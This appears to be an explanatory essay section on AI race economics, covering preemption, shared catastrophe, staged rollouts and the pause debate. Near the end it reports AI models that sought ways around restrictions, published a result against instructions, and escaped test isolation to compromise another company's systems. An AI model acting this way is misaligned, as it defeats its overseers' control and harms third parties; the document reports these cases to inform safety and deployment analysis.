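Suppose the developer of the three-level technology again has a belief of 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.9, and will learn the state next period whatever its level. As before, jumping to level 2 today is worth 1.2, and waiting is worth 6 × 0.9 = 5.4.

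Now suppose that, with probability p, a rival jumps to level 2 just before the developer's next decision and leaves the developer with nothing. Waiting is then worth 5.4(1 − p), which is more than the 1.2 from jumping today only if p is below 0.78. If p is higher, the forward-looking developer jumps today, just as the myopic one does.

The threat of preemption has the same effect as impatience. With probability p, a rival preempts the developer before it can collect next period's payoff, so the developer values that payoff at 0.9(1 − p) of its size instead of 0.9. When p is 0.78, this is about 0.2, the discount factor at which a developer without rivals would stop waiting.

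The developer is even less willing to wait if a rival's mistake would hurt it too. Suppose it also loses 12 if the rival jumps and the technology is harmful. Its expected loss from being preempted is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 12 = 4.32, so waiting is worth 5.4(1 − p) − 4.32p. Because waiting no longer protects the developer from the harm if the rival jumps first, it beats jumping only while p is below 0.43.

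*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) is the classic analysis of how far this pressure can go. Suppose a technology gets cheaper every year. The first firm to adopt it would earn 2 by adopting in year one, 4 in year two, and so on up to 10 in year five, while the second firm earns 4. A firm without rivals would wait until year five. But if its rival plans to adopt in year five, the firm does better to adopt in year four and earn 8. The rival would then prefer to adopt a little before that, and the firm a little before the rival. If they can adopt at any moment, the undercutting continues back to year two, when both firms earn 4 and there is no longer any advantage in being first. This happens even though both firms looked ahead correctly.

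Competing firms do not always race to preempt each other. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, combined preemption with the option value of waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, recounts Weeds's finding that both firms may delay if the value of the prize is volatile enough and the research may fail. Weeds compares them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

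### When everyone would suffer the harm

The effect of a shared harm depends on what the developer expects its rival to do. Suppose two developers with a belief of 0.6 decide simultaneously today whether to jump to level 2 or wait. If they move together, each has an even chance of getting the gain of 10. If either jumps and the technology is harmful, both lose 12. If both wait, they learn whether the technology is beneficial and go ahead next period only if it is. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

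| | Rival waits | Rival jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 2.7 | −4.8 |
| Developer jumps | 1.2 | −1.8 |

Each developer does best to copy the other, so both waiting and both jumping are equilibria, although each developer expects to lose 1.8 if both jump. Once the rival is certain to jump, the developer faces the same risk of harm whether it waits or jumps, so its choice depends only on the chance of the prize. If the harm were 120 instead of 12, the payoffs in the right-hand column would be −48 for waiting and −45 for jumping, and jumping would still be better by 3.

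Tan calls this the cancellation effect and applies it to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. In Tan's model, players may deploy a technology even when they expect deployment to leave them worse off than if nobody had it. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

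The harm cancels out only if the rival will go ahead whatever the developer does. In the left-hand column of the table, the harm counts in full. With a harm of 12, a developer should jump if it thinks the probability that its rival will jump is above one third. With a harm of 120, it should jump only if that probability is above 94%. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, that the rival will keep accelerating, and that coming second is worth almost nothing. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the stage before a race, in which restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

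### Treating a rival as if it stood still

In Tan's model, the rival's acceleration is taken as given, whereas Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can see each other stop and respond. Two firms raise their technology levels at the same fixed speed, and each can stop at any time but cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the rate at which disasters arrive depends on the higher of the two levels. If both firms stop before a disaster, the risk ends and they keep earning profits.

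Unlike in the earlier models, the firms here know the disaster rate at every level. All they learn about the technology is that disaster has not struck yet, and their plans already assume this, since a disaster would leave them nothing to decide. So neither going further nor waiting teaches them anything that would change their plans. If these firms go too far, the reason cannot be that they undervalue information.

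A firm gains by going slightly further as long as the percentage increase in its profit is larger than the added chance of disaster. If the next small step would raise profit by 5% and carry a 3% chance of losing everything, the firm should take it. The percentage increase depends on the rival's level, and Fudenberg and Koh use two simple assumptions about the rival to find bounds on how far the race goes.

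The lower bound is the level at which a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival is stuck at level zero. The upper bound is the level at which a firm would stop if it always believed that its rival was about to stop. The firm is always wrong, because the rival keeps up, but it keeps assuming the same thing. It resembles a myopic developer, who plans as though its current belief were final, except that it treats its rival's current level as final.

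Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the higher of the two final levels lies between these bounds in every equilibrium. In one of their examples, a firm at level x with a rival at level y earns, up to a constant factor,

exp(βx) · exp(γx) / (exp(γx) + exp(γy))

The first factor is the size of the prize, and the rest is the firm's share of it. With a higher γ, a lead brings a larger share. Let β be 0.3 and γ be 1, and let the disaster rate be 0.2 exp(0.4l), where l is the higher of the two levels.

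When the firms are level, a firm that assumes its rival has stopped expects its profit to grow at a rate of 0.8, with 0.3 from the larger prize and 0.5 from its growing share. It stops when the disaster rate reaches 0.8, which happens at log(4)/0.4, or about 3.47. The monopolist already has most of the market, so it has less share to gain and stops at about 1.91.

Neither firm's share grows while both advance, so their profits grow at a rate of only 0.3. If the firms could commit to stopping together, they would stop at level 1.01, where the disaster rate reaches 0.3.

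| Who chooses | Level at which it stops | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms that commit to stopping together | 1.01 | 22% |
| Monopolist (lower bound) | 1.91 | 44% |
| Firm that treats its rival as frozen (upper bound) | 3.47 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which one firm always stops first, and with these numbers both firms go to the upper bound. Neither believes that its rival has stopped. But if one firm did stop at 1.01, the other would go on to about 2.34. The share of the firm that stopped would fall from 50% to 21%, and the danger would keep growing. A firm can end the danger by stopping only at 3.47, where the disaster rate is so high that its rival would stop as soon as it saw the firm stop.

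A more dangerous technology shortens this race. Doubling the initial disaster rate to 0.4 lowers the upper bound from 3.47 to 1.73. In Tan's model, by contrast, a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone. The two results differ less when the danger continues after the firms have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that in this case only the growth of the danger restrains the firms, and that higher background risk can prolong the race because the firms have less to lose.

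### Slow news and distrust

Those bounds hold only if each firm sees at once that its rival has stopped and is sure that the rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh drop both assumptions in an example where the firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. Stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, while racing until disaster is worth 1.18 times current profit. A race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average.

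Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay averages more than 15 units of time, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, though stopping together remains one too. In this example, the delay alone can sustain the race only if the news takes much longer to arrive than the disaster. With shorter delays, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may go too far before either does. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the delay is short enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to it.

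Distrust can do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and news takes two units of time on average. If a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below 8.7%, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, they may race or stop at once. Above 17.4%, a firm may be willing to stop first. If the chance is 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4%. These thresholds are low because racing is much worse than stopping together in this example. They would be higher if rivalry were more profitable or disaster less likely.

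When trust is low, faster news that a rival has stopped can make a race to disaster harder to avoid. If the chance that the rival is rational is 8.3%, the firms can stop together when the news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, and a firm may be willing to stop first when it takes less than about 0.56. Between those two delays, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. The news arrives soon enough that each firm is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, but too late to make stopping first worthwhile.

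### When firms can pause

Real developers can pause and start again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed between zero and one at every moment, while safety research by others advances at a constant speed g. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. A firm can "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety research does. Waiting is valuable because it makes a given level of capability safer, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's extension, where researchers may find a remedy for a harmful technology. Here too, the firms know the risks and learn nothing about the technology by waiting.

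Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate α when its own capability rises at full speed and shrinks at a rate β when its rival's does. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, moving at a fraction g of full speed, their profits grow at g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, and the firms jointly prefer to pace if the disaster rate λ is higher than this gain. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α of growth, so it will slow down alone only at a higher disaster rate.

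Let α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and let the disaster rate be the same at every distance ahead of safety. The three cases below concern equilibria in which firms base their decisions only on current capabilities and the state of safety.

| Disaster rate | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race, and never settle into permanent pacing from level positions on the safety frontier |
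| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Can pace, but always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

With a disaster rate of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 0.345. Both firms would prefer to pace, but if each expects the other to race, both race. In this middle case, both firms have counted the benefit of waiting correctly, although an outsider might conclude that they ignore it. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a pacing firm then gives up less growth. If g is 0.9, the two cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

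Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies often use AI models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys. A firm that races secretly can then build a lead before its rival responds. With a disaster rate of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag between development and deployment is at most 0.61 units of time, a little over half the average time a race would last before a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress.

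### When waiting teaches

Neither of these models includes the wish to learn. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states will deploy a risky technology before they have learnt how to make it safer. Their examples are the atomic bomb and military uses of AI.

In their model, two states gain technical knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can wait to understand the technology better or deploy one of the versions it can already build. More capable versions improve a state's chance of winning but carry a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that waits may learn how to get the same capability more safely, unless its rival deploys first.

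Stafford and colleagues find that whether a closer race raises the risk of disaster depends on how hostile the states are. A state that is far behind waits, because it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners. A laggard that would not much mind its rival winning also waits. In both cases, the risk rises if the laggard catches up. But a hostile state that is only a little behind may gamble on a version of the technology it does not yet understand, and the risk then falls if it catches up. In their model, greater hostility never reduces the risk, and it can lead a state to deploy early to stop its rival from deploying something more dangerous.

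Learning to make a technology safer may even increase the risk. Suppose a state chooses the slow version of a weapon, which has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, over the fast version, which has a 40% chance. If research cuts the danger of the fast version to 20%, the state may switch to it, raising the risk from 5% to 20%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough that the state already uses the fast version, because it has nothing faster to switch to.

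### How impatient does a race make developers look?

The model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of a race. Three AI labs each decide how much of their computing power to use to make their models more capable. The faster they go, the less time safety research has to reduce the danger before models reach each new level of capability. In Gan's main scenario, the labs take 18 months to go from models that automate the work of machine-learning engineers to models that surpass top human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%.

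At the racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (the disaster rate added up over time) by 0.083. Gan's labs discount the future by only 0.25% a month, and each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. These two factors alone would make a lab refuse to wait another month unless the delay cut the hazard by at least 0.0075. In the model, the contest for the prize accounts for the rest of the 0.083. An observer who ignored the rivals and assumed that a single lab bore all the danger would infer a discount rate of 8.3% a month. At that rate, a dollar a year from now is worth 37 cents today, whereas Gan's labs value it at 97 cents.

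Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them from the behaviour of real labs. Gan then set the strength of the contest at whatever value would make labs race at the assumed speed, so by construction the contest explains whatever the other motives don't. The result is more useful as a measure of how strong competition would have to be to make patient labs go this fast.

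Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The paradox is stronger here than in the three-level example, where a myopic developer that jumped at least expected to gain. They also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe if one of them succeeds.

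### A race between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether people race in this way. Participants were paired online and played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

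Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. The players knew this rule, so they had nothing to discover about the technology.

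In a game of nine rounds (the expected length), two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. The table shows what other choices would earn in a game of that length, and how often players chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Each player's expected payoff if both always choose Unsafe | Expected payoff from one Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
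|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 109 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 27 | 103 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 7 | 99 | 56.4% |

The third column shows how strong the incentive was to undercut a cautious rival. One Unsafe choice won the whole prize instead of half, at little risk. But if both players kept trying to outdo each other, they could lose most of what they would have earned by playing safe. Both choosing Unsafe throughout would earn them slightly more than playing safe only if the maximum risk was 10%.

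Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two groups. A separate test of how much each player liked gambling did not predict their choices.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. In an analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was only just significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players with a lead chose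 Unsafe slightly more often. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more risk the race led them to take. That would require a comparison group playing alone for a fixed target. The results suggest that people respond more readily to a rival's risks than to a large change in their own risks, which fits the models in which each firm's restraint depends on what it expects of the other.

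### Pushing on to learn and pushing on to win

A developer may therefore go past its one-shot optimum for two different reasons. With a belief of 0.5, the lone developer of the three-level technology runs a pilot it expects to lose money on, because learning the result is worth more than the expected loss. A developer in a race might run the same pilot to reach level 2 before its rival, so someone who saw only the pilot could not tell which reason was behind it.

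A race can reduce the time a developer will take to read a result. Suppose a developer with a belief of 0.6 has reached level 1 and can find out the state by pausing briefly before level 2. The pause raises its expected payoff from 1.2 to 4.8. If a rival would take everything during the pause with probability p, leaving the developer with neither gain nor loss, the expected payoff from pausing falls to 4.8(1 − p), so the developer skips the pause once p is above 0.75. It then goes on to level 2 without using what it could have learned from level 1. A race can therefore remove the benefit of learning by doing as well as the benefit of learning by waiting.

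Developers in a race may also respond differently to bad news. If a poor result lowers the belief to 0.3, a lone developer that went to level 1 to learn stops, because it expects to lose 1.5 at level 1 and 5.4 at level 2. But if a rival is certain to go to level 2 anyway, and any harm would fall on both, the developer cannot avoid the harm by stopping. It therefore continues, because that keeps an even chance of the gain, worth 1.5 on average.

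Another test is whether a developer would slow down if its rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so," and report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that the companies could make a pause enforceable. If both meant what they said, rivalry explains at least part of their companies' pace, since a developer that pushed on only to learn would have no reason to stop when its rivals did. But such statements are easy to make, and a company that is racing its rivals may also be pushing on to learn.

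## When should a technology be deployed if use itself is informative?

So far, a technology's level has covered both how far developers have built it and how widely people use it. Deciding when to release a technology requires separating the two, because developing it shows what it can do, while deploying it shows what happens once people use it.

A company can find out in its laboratory whether a language model writes good essays, but not whether students who have the model will learn less. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that laboratory tests may detect only direct effects and miss those that appear once people change their behaviour. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless at first but have broader effects after its release.

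According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited use by the company's own staff of a model designed to work alone for long periods exposed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

Development can also do harm before any release, since testing a model that is capable of hacking carries some of the risks of deploying it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* warns that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models whose hacking abilities were being tested internally got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

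### When harm comes to light with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. With probability h (1 − μ in the notation used so far), the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ per year. Every sector using the new technology then suffers damage, which is greater if the technology is more capable. With probability η, a sector cannot switch back to the old technology.

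The crucial assumption is that the disaster's timing does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so a year without a disaster is equally good news whether every sector uses it or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity, but they consider it reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

A sector should use the new technology when

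extra output per year > h · λ · η · (loss from being stuck with it after a disaster)

The loss includes the present value of all later damage, plus the output the old technology would have produced minus what the new one still produces. Since no one learns anything from use, no sector adopts the technology in order to learn. As years pass without damage, h falls and the new technology's lead over the old one grows, until the gain from adopting it exceeds the risk.

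In the 2023 version of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which h starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the discount rate is 4%. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. The table shows what the condition implies.

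| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology should start to spread sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18. But it should take longer to reach every sector, about 59 years instead of 43, because its damage also grows faster. At a 4% discount rate, damage that grows by 3.8% a year adds up to 500 times the first year's damage, compared with 71 times if it grows by 2.6%.

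Adoption is gradual here because sectors differ. Each sector switches all at once, and those with the least to lose from a disaster switch first. Waiting is also more attractive in this example because the two technologies start out equally productive, so delay sacrifices no output at first. If the new technology were much more productive from the start, it should spread sooner.

### When only use reveals the harm

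Gans reverses the crucial assumption, so that society can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it. There are two periods, and society chooses how widely to use AI in each, from x = 0 (nobody) to x = 1 (everybody). Full use brings a benefit b per period, but if the technology is harmful, it also causes damage d, which is greater than b. The chance that society discovers the harm during the first period equals that period's x.

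Suppose first that society can withdraw the technology. Full use in the first period is then worth

b − hd + δ(1 − h)b

The last term is the second-period benefit, which society receives only if the technology proves safe. The total is positive when h is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in this denominator, but the payoff implies a plus.) With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, the cutoff is 0.49. If society expected to learn nothing, the cutoff would be one third. The prospect of learning therefore justifies full use when h is between one third and 0.49, even though society expects a loss in the first period.

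Now suppose that use can never fall. If society goes ahead at all, the best first-period share is

x = 1/2 + (b − hd) / (2δh(d − b))

with a maximum of 1. When the expected benefit and damage are equal, the best share is exactly one half. Wider use makes it more likely that society discovers a harm, but leaves less of the technology to hold back after the discovery. The value of learning is proportional to x(1 − x), which is highest in the middle.

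The table gives the best first-period use for the same values of b, d and δ. In the last two rows, a harmful technology has a 50% chance of being identified as harmful during the first period, regardless of how much it is used.

| How harm comes to light | Can society reduce use later? | h = 0.30 | h = 0.35 | h = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Either | Everybody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Only through use | Yes | Everybody | Everybody | Everybody |
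| Only through use | No | 59% | 46% | Nobody |
| With time | Yes | Everybody | Nobody | Nobody |
| With time | No | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Gans calls the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning". The two models lead to different recommendations mainly because they make different assumptions about whether harm can be discovered without use. If it can, society has no reason to adopt early to learn, and irreversibility gives it a reason to wait. If it can't, society learns nothing by waiting. Irreversibility then makes an optimistic society more cautious, but a mildly pessimistic one should still start using the technology.

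Each assumption fits some harms of AI. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps someone break into a computer network, but its effect on schools depends on what teachers and students do with it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may speed up learning in practice, and suggest that this could justify trying a technology in a few sectors.

The case for fast adoption is weakest for harms that appear only after both use and time. If a harm takes five years to show, rapid adoption means nearly everyone will be using the technology before anyone sees the harm. Gans's model excludes such delays, because full use reveals any harm by the end of the first period.

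### Who pays for the harm

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, matters in both models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. In the sector with the most to lose, damage is five times output. With the technology that grows by 2.6% a year, a firm there would adopt after 29 years instead of 43 if it bore damage of only twice its output. Full liability would remove the difference, provided the firm could pay.

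When only use reveals harm, liability can also discourage informative trials. In Gans's model with h = 0.45 and reversible use, the first period has an expected loss of 0.35, and the second has an expected gain of 0.495 after discounting. A developer that paid for all the damage and kept all the benefits would release the technology, which is also the best choice for society. But if rivals copied the technology once it had proved safe and took the second-period gain, the developer would expect only the first-period loss and would not release it.

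Gans cites Galasso and Luo (2022), who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. The drop shows that the threat of liability can have a large effect on innovation, but not whether the missing implants would have been good ones.

A developer may also disagree with society about the risk. Suppose a release would earn the developer 10 but might cause harm of 100. Society puts the chance of harm at 20%, so it expects harm of 20 and would not want an immediate release. The developer puts the chance at 5%, so even with full liability it expects to pay only 5 and goes ahead. A regulator could correct this by multiplying the penalty by four, but only if it knew what the developer believed.

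### Testing on a few people first

This disagreement is central to Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Their developer can release an algorithm to everyone at once or test it on a limited group, and then decide whether to release it widely. A test on n people produces information with probability

(n/κ)^α

where κ is the number of people that would make information certain, and α is below 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a test on 100 people is informative 10% of the time and one on 2,500 people half of the time. The closer α is to zero, the more a very small test can reveal.

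If small tests are informative, society can learn from use while exposing few people, so it doesn't have to choose between slow and fast adoption. But in this model, a test still leaves some uncertainty, because the long-run effects may differ from what the test shows.

Developers left to themselves do not make the best choice for society, because they ignore harm to people outside the transaction and may be too optimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes on expected or actual harm generally fail to correct this when developers' beliefs are private. They propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow an algorithm's immediate release or require a test, and then use the result to approve or withdraw it. This achieves the best outcome as judged by society's beliefs, without the regulator needing to know the developer's beliefs. If society's beliefs are wrong, the policy may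 be wrong too.

In an earlier version, Guerreiro and colleagues gave liability a larger role. They found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough on its own, but mandatory testing with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. This held even for developers that could not pay for all the harm they might cause.

Guerreiro and colleagues say that many people once found it implausible that firms would restrict a release to learn about its risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a firm doing this.

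### What a pilot buys

Firms that buy AI also have a timing problem, since a system they install today may soon be out of date. In Tewari's model, a firm can deploy now, run a pilot or wait. In the next period, the firm sees how capable the best AI has become. If it piloted or waited, it can then decide whether to deploy.

The value of using AI in a period is the firm's skill in using it multiplied by the AI's capability. In Tewari's example, the firm's skill is 0.8, the AI's capability is 1 today, and deployment costs 2. Deploying raises the firm's skill to 1.0 by next period. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises the firm's skill to 1.2, but brings no other benefit. The discount factor is 0.95.

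Suppose that the expected capability next period is 1.8, and that a system installed today would capture only 20% of the improvement. The installed system would then have an expected capability of 1.16, so deploying now is worth

0.8 × 1 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.0 × 1.16 = −0.098

A firm that waits will deploy next period only if capability exceeds 2.5, because 0.8 × 2.5 just covers the cost of 2. With Tewari's probabilities, this has a 5% chance, and waiting is worth 0.014. After a pilot, the firm will deploy if capability exceeds 1.67, which has a 57% chance. The later choice is then worth 0.237, or 0.117 after paying for the pilot, so the firm should run the pilot.

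A pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than the value it adds to the later choice, which is about 0.223 here. It is the best option only if it is also better than deploying now. The table gives Tewari's values for other cases.

| Expected capability next period | Share of improvement an installed system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
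| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

If a system is hard to upgrade, faster progress favours the pilot, because progress makes the firm's skill more valuable and a pilot doesn't tie the firm to today's system. The firm should deploy at once if the system is easy to upgrade. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, chose the numbers as illustrations rather than estimating them from real companies.

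Unlike the pilot in the three-level example, this one gives the firm a known amount of skill but no result that could change its mind about whether the technology is beneficial. The firm learns about the AI's capability over time, whatever it does. Tewari acknowledges that a real pilot may be more valuable because it may also show whether a use is viable. A pilot may therefore be worth running for the skill, the information or both, but a demonstration that provides neither is a waste of money. Tewari also advises firms to decide beforehand what would lead them to move from a pilot to deployment and what would lead them to end it.

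### A staged rollout in medicine

Suppose a regulator approves a pilot in which a company's AI prescribes acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

The first stage shows how often a physician disagrees with the AI, and the physician can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, physicians still see every decision, but a mistake may already have affected someone. How much the stages reveal depends on how common mistakes are.

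| How often the AI makes a serious mistake | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 50 | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The pilot would probably reveal common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones, and the weekly samples would cover only some of the later patients. Physicians who review prescriptions also learn little about whether patients got better, unless someone follows up with the patients. If 500 patients sign up within a few weeks, the pilot could reach its last stage before a slow-developing side effect appeared.

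The results could stop this rollout, since the regulator can end the pilot and the company can withdraw its software. But each new stage begins after a set number of patients, and that number doesn't determine how many mistakes are too many. Someone has to set that limit separately, preferably before the results come in. For acne creams, the likely harm from a missed mistake is small, so this is a sensible place to start. The results would be weaker evidence about an AI that prescribed more dangerous drugs.

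### Staged deployment at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI reviews a model before internal deployment and again before release. During research, the company can learn what the model is capable of and whether its containment works. Internal deployment shows how the model behaves when staff use it for long, real tasks, and release shows what a far larger and more varied group of people will do with it, including those who want to misuse it.

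Use can reveal a reason to stop a rollout, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model. After staff use exposed the unwanted behaviour, OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access under continued monitoring.

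Even this small deployment was not fully reversible. The model had published one of its results outside the company, against instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already seen the result and used it in their own work. It was a harmless improvement to a training method, but information useful to attackers would have been equally hard to take back.

The reviews can also delay a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, as quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes moving the checks earlier, so that a company would need safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

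In the medical example, a regulator that earns nothing from the AI can act on the result. OpenAI judges its own evidence while it competes with other laboratories, so it has more reason than the regulator to interpret an unclear result favourably.

### The argument over pausing AI

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months before training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* notes that no discernible pause followed.

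Opponents of a pause argue that it would have delayed much of what developers have since learned from scaling. The long-running model is evidence for this argument, because its failures came from a persistence that earlier models lacked, so more study of GPT-4 would probably not have revealed them. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", meaning release in stages with changes along the way. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the only way to address the risks properly is "to ship product and learn". Gans likewise argues that a pause is not necessarily the cautious choice if harms are discovered only through use.

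A six-month pause, however, would have delayed both these lessons and the more capable models by about six months. If developers learn only by raising the level, a developer that pauses will know no more when it reaches the next level than one that does not. The pause would then have postponed the benefits without making the next step any safer. Its value depends on what people do in the meantime, such as studying existing results or building safeguards. The 2023 letter called for work of this kind, with laboratories and outside experts developing shared safety protocols during the pause.

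Supporters of a pause reply that the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence about rare harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and the average wait is 20 years, so three years without one lower that chance only to 17.7%. If the average wait were one year, the same three years would lower it to 1.2%. Years without a disaster are therefore good evidence against harms that would have appeared quickly, but not against slow or rare ones. They are even weaker evidence if the danger begins only at a higher level of capability than anyone has reached. But a pause that consists only of waiting would also teach little, since six months without a disaster would lower the 20% chance only to 19.6%.

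Supporters also point out that lessons help only if developers act on them. OpenAI acted on what it learned from the long-running model, but some of the harm from the Hugging Face incident fell on another company. Even if a developer improves its next model by learning from harm to others, it may have been wrong to take the risk.

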